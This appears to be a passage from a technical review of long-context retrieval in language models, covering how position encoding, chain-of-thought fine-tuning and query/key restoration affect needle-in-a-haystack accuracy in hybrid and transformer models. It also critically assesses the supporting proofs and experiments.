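Qiao and colleagues removed this encoding from the full-attention layers of the hybrid with 128-token windows and kept it in the windowed layers, which can still track the order of nearby words. They trained both versions from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. These are the results for the 665-million-parameter models, with long tests of 16,000 tokens:

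| Test | With position encoding | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Eight needle tests, average | 65.9% | 82.3% |
| Hardest single needle | 64.0% | 66.5% |
| Several values for one key | 44.1% | 85.5% |
| Hardest multi-key test | 17.0% | 48.5% |
| Finding the most frequent words | 35.0% | 0.5% |
| 19 short tests, average | 41.3% | 41.3% |

The change affected only the full-attention layers. It greatly improved lookup and left the average on short tests the same, which supports the claim that those layers do the long-range retrieval. But it didn't help with long texts in general. The model almost completely lost the ability to find the most frequent words, and the average gain over all of RULER was only about seven points.

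Liu and colleagues built hybrid models in which half the heads of each layer had full attention without position encoding, while the other half used windowed attention, linear attention or rotary encoding. Adding random noise to the second half lowered scores on long-context tests more than adding it to the first half, which complicates the division of labour between the two kinds of head.

A head with a 128-token window can't itself fetch a needle from thousands of tokens back. It may help prepare the query or use the result, or the noise may damage text processing in general. Liu and colleagues do not compare the loss in retrieval with the damage to ordinary prediction, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In their attention measurements, full-attention heads without position encoding were more likely to attend to the needle than heads with rotary encoding. But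 they spread their attention more widely, which may be why a model needs the other heads to reduce noise.

### Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning

A short period of further training can undo much of a model's ability to retrieve. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned HypeNet hybrids on chain-of-thought data, which consists of solutions with the intermediate steps written out. After 100 steps, or at most 210 million tokens, HypeNet-9B's accuracy at finding a number among 256,000 tokens of essays fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. The same training raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 15.3% to 62.3%.

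The damage depended strongly on length. At 32,000 tokens, the same fine-tuning improved the score from 64.2% to 89.0%. The model still found every needle in the easiest version of the test, where the haystack is a few repeated sentences. HypeNet-5B's score fell much less at 256,000 tokens, from 93.4% to 83.6%.

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers did not cause this harm. It raised HypeNet-9B's score at 256,000 tokens from 67.2% to 78.4%, while chain-of-thought data focused on programming lowered it to 22.4%. The written-out reasoning is therefore a plausible cause. But the datasets also differ in subject, and the programming data did not harm every model. According to the results table, it raised HypeNet-5B's score on the hardest single-needle test from 75.2% to 91.4%.

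### The gradient argument

Zhou and colleagues trace the damage to the way training adjusts attention. Let eₜᵢ be the score qₜ·kᵢ / √d and gₜ the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output oₜ. Then

∂Loss/∂eₜᵢ = αₜᵢ gₜ · (vᵢ − oₜ)

A training step raises a head's attention score for a position if the value at that position would improve the prediction compared with the head's current output. The updates to the query and key matrices sum these signals over all pairs of positions. If the signals from distant pairs are weak, nearby pairs determine most of the update.

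To argue that they are weak, Zhou and colleagues model reasoning as a Markov chain, a sequence of hidden states in which each state depends only on the one before. The correlation between two states τ tokens apart then shrinks at least as fast as ρ^τ, where ρ is a number below 1 that describes the chain. From this they derive a limit on the average size of the gradient at distance τ:

average of |∂Loss/∂e| ≤ C · exp(−τ/W), with W = −1 / ln ρ

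For ρ = 0.99, W is about 100 tokens, and the limit falls by a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 tokens. This decay does not cut off the signal to the value matrices, however long the text is, because each position also attends to itself. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning harms the queries and keys but improves the values.

The assumptions are strong. The last line of a solution may reuse a number from the first, and a simple chain can represent this only if every state in between carries that number. The proof also assumes that the model is already close to optimal for the training text, so that its gradients average to zero, but fine-tuning is useful precisely when the model is not yet close to optimal.

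The proof also has a gap. It bounds the size of the average gradient, but the theorem concerns the gradient's average size. A gradient that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half has an average of 0 but an average size of 1, so a bound on the first does not imply a bound on the second.

Even if the theorem is correct, it would not explain the damage on its own, because a weak signal from distant pairs leaves their attention unchanged. The damage must come from the updates for nearby pairs, which change matrices that distant retrieval also uses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also applies to ordinary text, so it does not explain why instruction data are harmless. They suggest that reasoning text creates a larger mismatch between how far back the model must look and how far the gradients reach.

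Their measurements support the explanation better than the proof does. In HypeNet-2B, the gradients did fall roughly exponentially with distance. In layer 33 of HypeNet-5B, the layer that changed most, 25 of the 32 heads attended to nearer tokens on average after fine-tuning than before.

### Putting back the old queries and keys

If the harm lies in the queries and keys, restoring them should repair it. Zhou and colleagues copied the query and key matrices from the model before fine-tuning back into its full-attention layers and kept everything else. This needs no training. The results for HypeNet-9B were:

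| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number among 64,000 tokens | 95.8% | 64.2% | 100.0% |
| Number among 128,000 tokens | 72.4% | 17.4% | 44.0% |
| Number among 256,000 tokens | 67.2% | 9.4% | 19.6% |
| Random identifier among 256,000 tokens | 52.0% | 22.8% | 42.6% |
| GSM8K | 15.3% | 62.3% | 59.3% |

The repair kept nearly all the progress in mathematics, but at 256,000 tokens it recovered only about a sixth of the lost accuracy at finding a number. Much of the damage must therefore lie outside these matrices, possibly because a query also depends on the vector that enters the layer, and fine-tuning changed the earlier layers that produce it.

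Tests on HypeNet-2B show more clearly that queries and keys matter. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy at finding a number among 128,000 tokens from 88.0% to 48.4%. Restoring the original queries and keys together raised it to 83.2%, compared with 79.0% for queries alone and 71.6% for keys alone. Restoring the value matrices instead lowered it further, to 36.6%. Keeping the queries and keys fixed during fine-tuning worked slightly less well than restoring them afterward, with an accuracy of 76.4%.

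### A test of the ablation score

In a pure transformer, every layer has full attention, so Zhou and colleagues had to choose which layers to repair. They picked the quarter that scored highest when they ablated queries and keys. If these layers do most of the retrieval and the damage is in their queries and keys, the repair should recover most of the lost performance.

| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After the repair |
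|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Number, 64,000 tokens | 90.2% | 59.6% | 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Identifier, 32,000 tokens | 99.8% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Identifier, 64,000 tokens | 81.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Identifier, 64,000 tokens | 99.6% | 90.8% | 93.4% |

It recovered very little in Mistral-7B, the only one of the three tested transformers that was severely damaged. The score may have selected the wrong layers, because it relies on extraction from fairly short documents, which may depend on different layers than finding a needle in 64,000 tokens. It can also miss layers whose function other layers can take over. Alternatively, the score may have selected the right layers and the damage may be elsewhere, as it partly was in HypeNet-9B.

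If restoring the queries and keys in every layer of Mistral-7B brought retrieval back, the poor recovery would be due to the choice of layers. Zhou and colleagues do not report this test or a repair of randomly chosen layers. They attribute the poor recovery to weaker long-context representations in the original model, but that model found 81% of the identifiers before fine-tuning.

Qwen2.5-7B lost almost none of its retrieval ability. In Qwen2.5-3B, which lost little, the gradients levelled off at long distances instead of continuing to fall exponentially. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many full-attention layers protect retrieval in pure transformers, although Mistral-7B shows that this protection is unreliable.

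### Training that targets retrieval heads

Fine-tuning can also improve the use of long texts. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to create training examples. A model answers an ordinary chat request twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads masked. The model then learns to prefer the normal answer y⁺ to the masked one y⁻ by minimising

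Loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − ln(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the normal answer gains probability relative to the masked one.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. Masking the same number of heads outside the retrieval set raised it to 47.2, so about a third of the gain did not depend on choosing retrieval heads. For Qwen3-8B, the method raised the score from 44.7 to 45.6, but masking random heads raised it slightly more, to 45.9.

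Most of Llama's gain came from summarising documents and ranking passages. Its score on synthetic recall rose only from 95.1 to 95.4, perhaps because there was little room for improvement, so the results are weak evidence of better verbatim retrieval. The training requests averaged 64 tokens and the answers 495, so the results do show that training on short texts need not harm performance on long ones.

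### Why layer importance for mathematics can stay the same

Nepal and colleagues removed whole layers, tested the models on mathematics, and found much more stability. The critical layers (layer 23 in Qwen2.5-7B, layers 15 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B) stayed the same in versions trained to follow instructions, to imitate a stronger reasoning model, or to solve problems through reinforcement learning. Training on written-out reasoning, which damaged retrieval in HypeNet, therefore did not change which layers were critical for mathematics in these models.

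These results need not conflict, because a model can get worse at retrieval while still relying on the same layers. Suppose a model finds 67% of needles, but only 5% without layer A and 60% without layer B. After fine-tuning, it finds 9%, which falls to 1% without layer A and 8% without layer B. The model has lost most of its retrieval ability, but what remains still depends far more on layer A than on layer B.

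The tasks also rely on attention in different ways. The mathematics problems are short, so a shift towards nearby tokens could leave performance intact or even improve it. Removing a whole layer also removes its feed-forward sublayer, so the resulting damage may not come from the loss of attention. In Llama's layer 18, removing the feed-forward sublayer caused almost all of the damage, and removing the attention had little effect. Changes to that layer's queries and keys would therefore hardly affect its measured importance for mathematics.

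Wu and colleagues found that the retrieval scores of base models correlate highly with those of their fine-tuned versions, which also suggests that retrieval mostly stays in the same heads. Those scores come from texts of up to 50,000 tokens, but the worst damage in HypeNet-9B appeared at 128,000 tokens and beyond.
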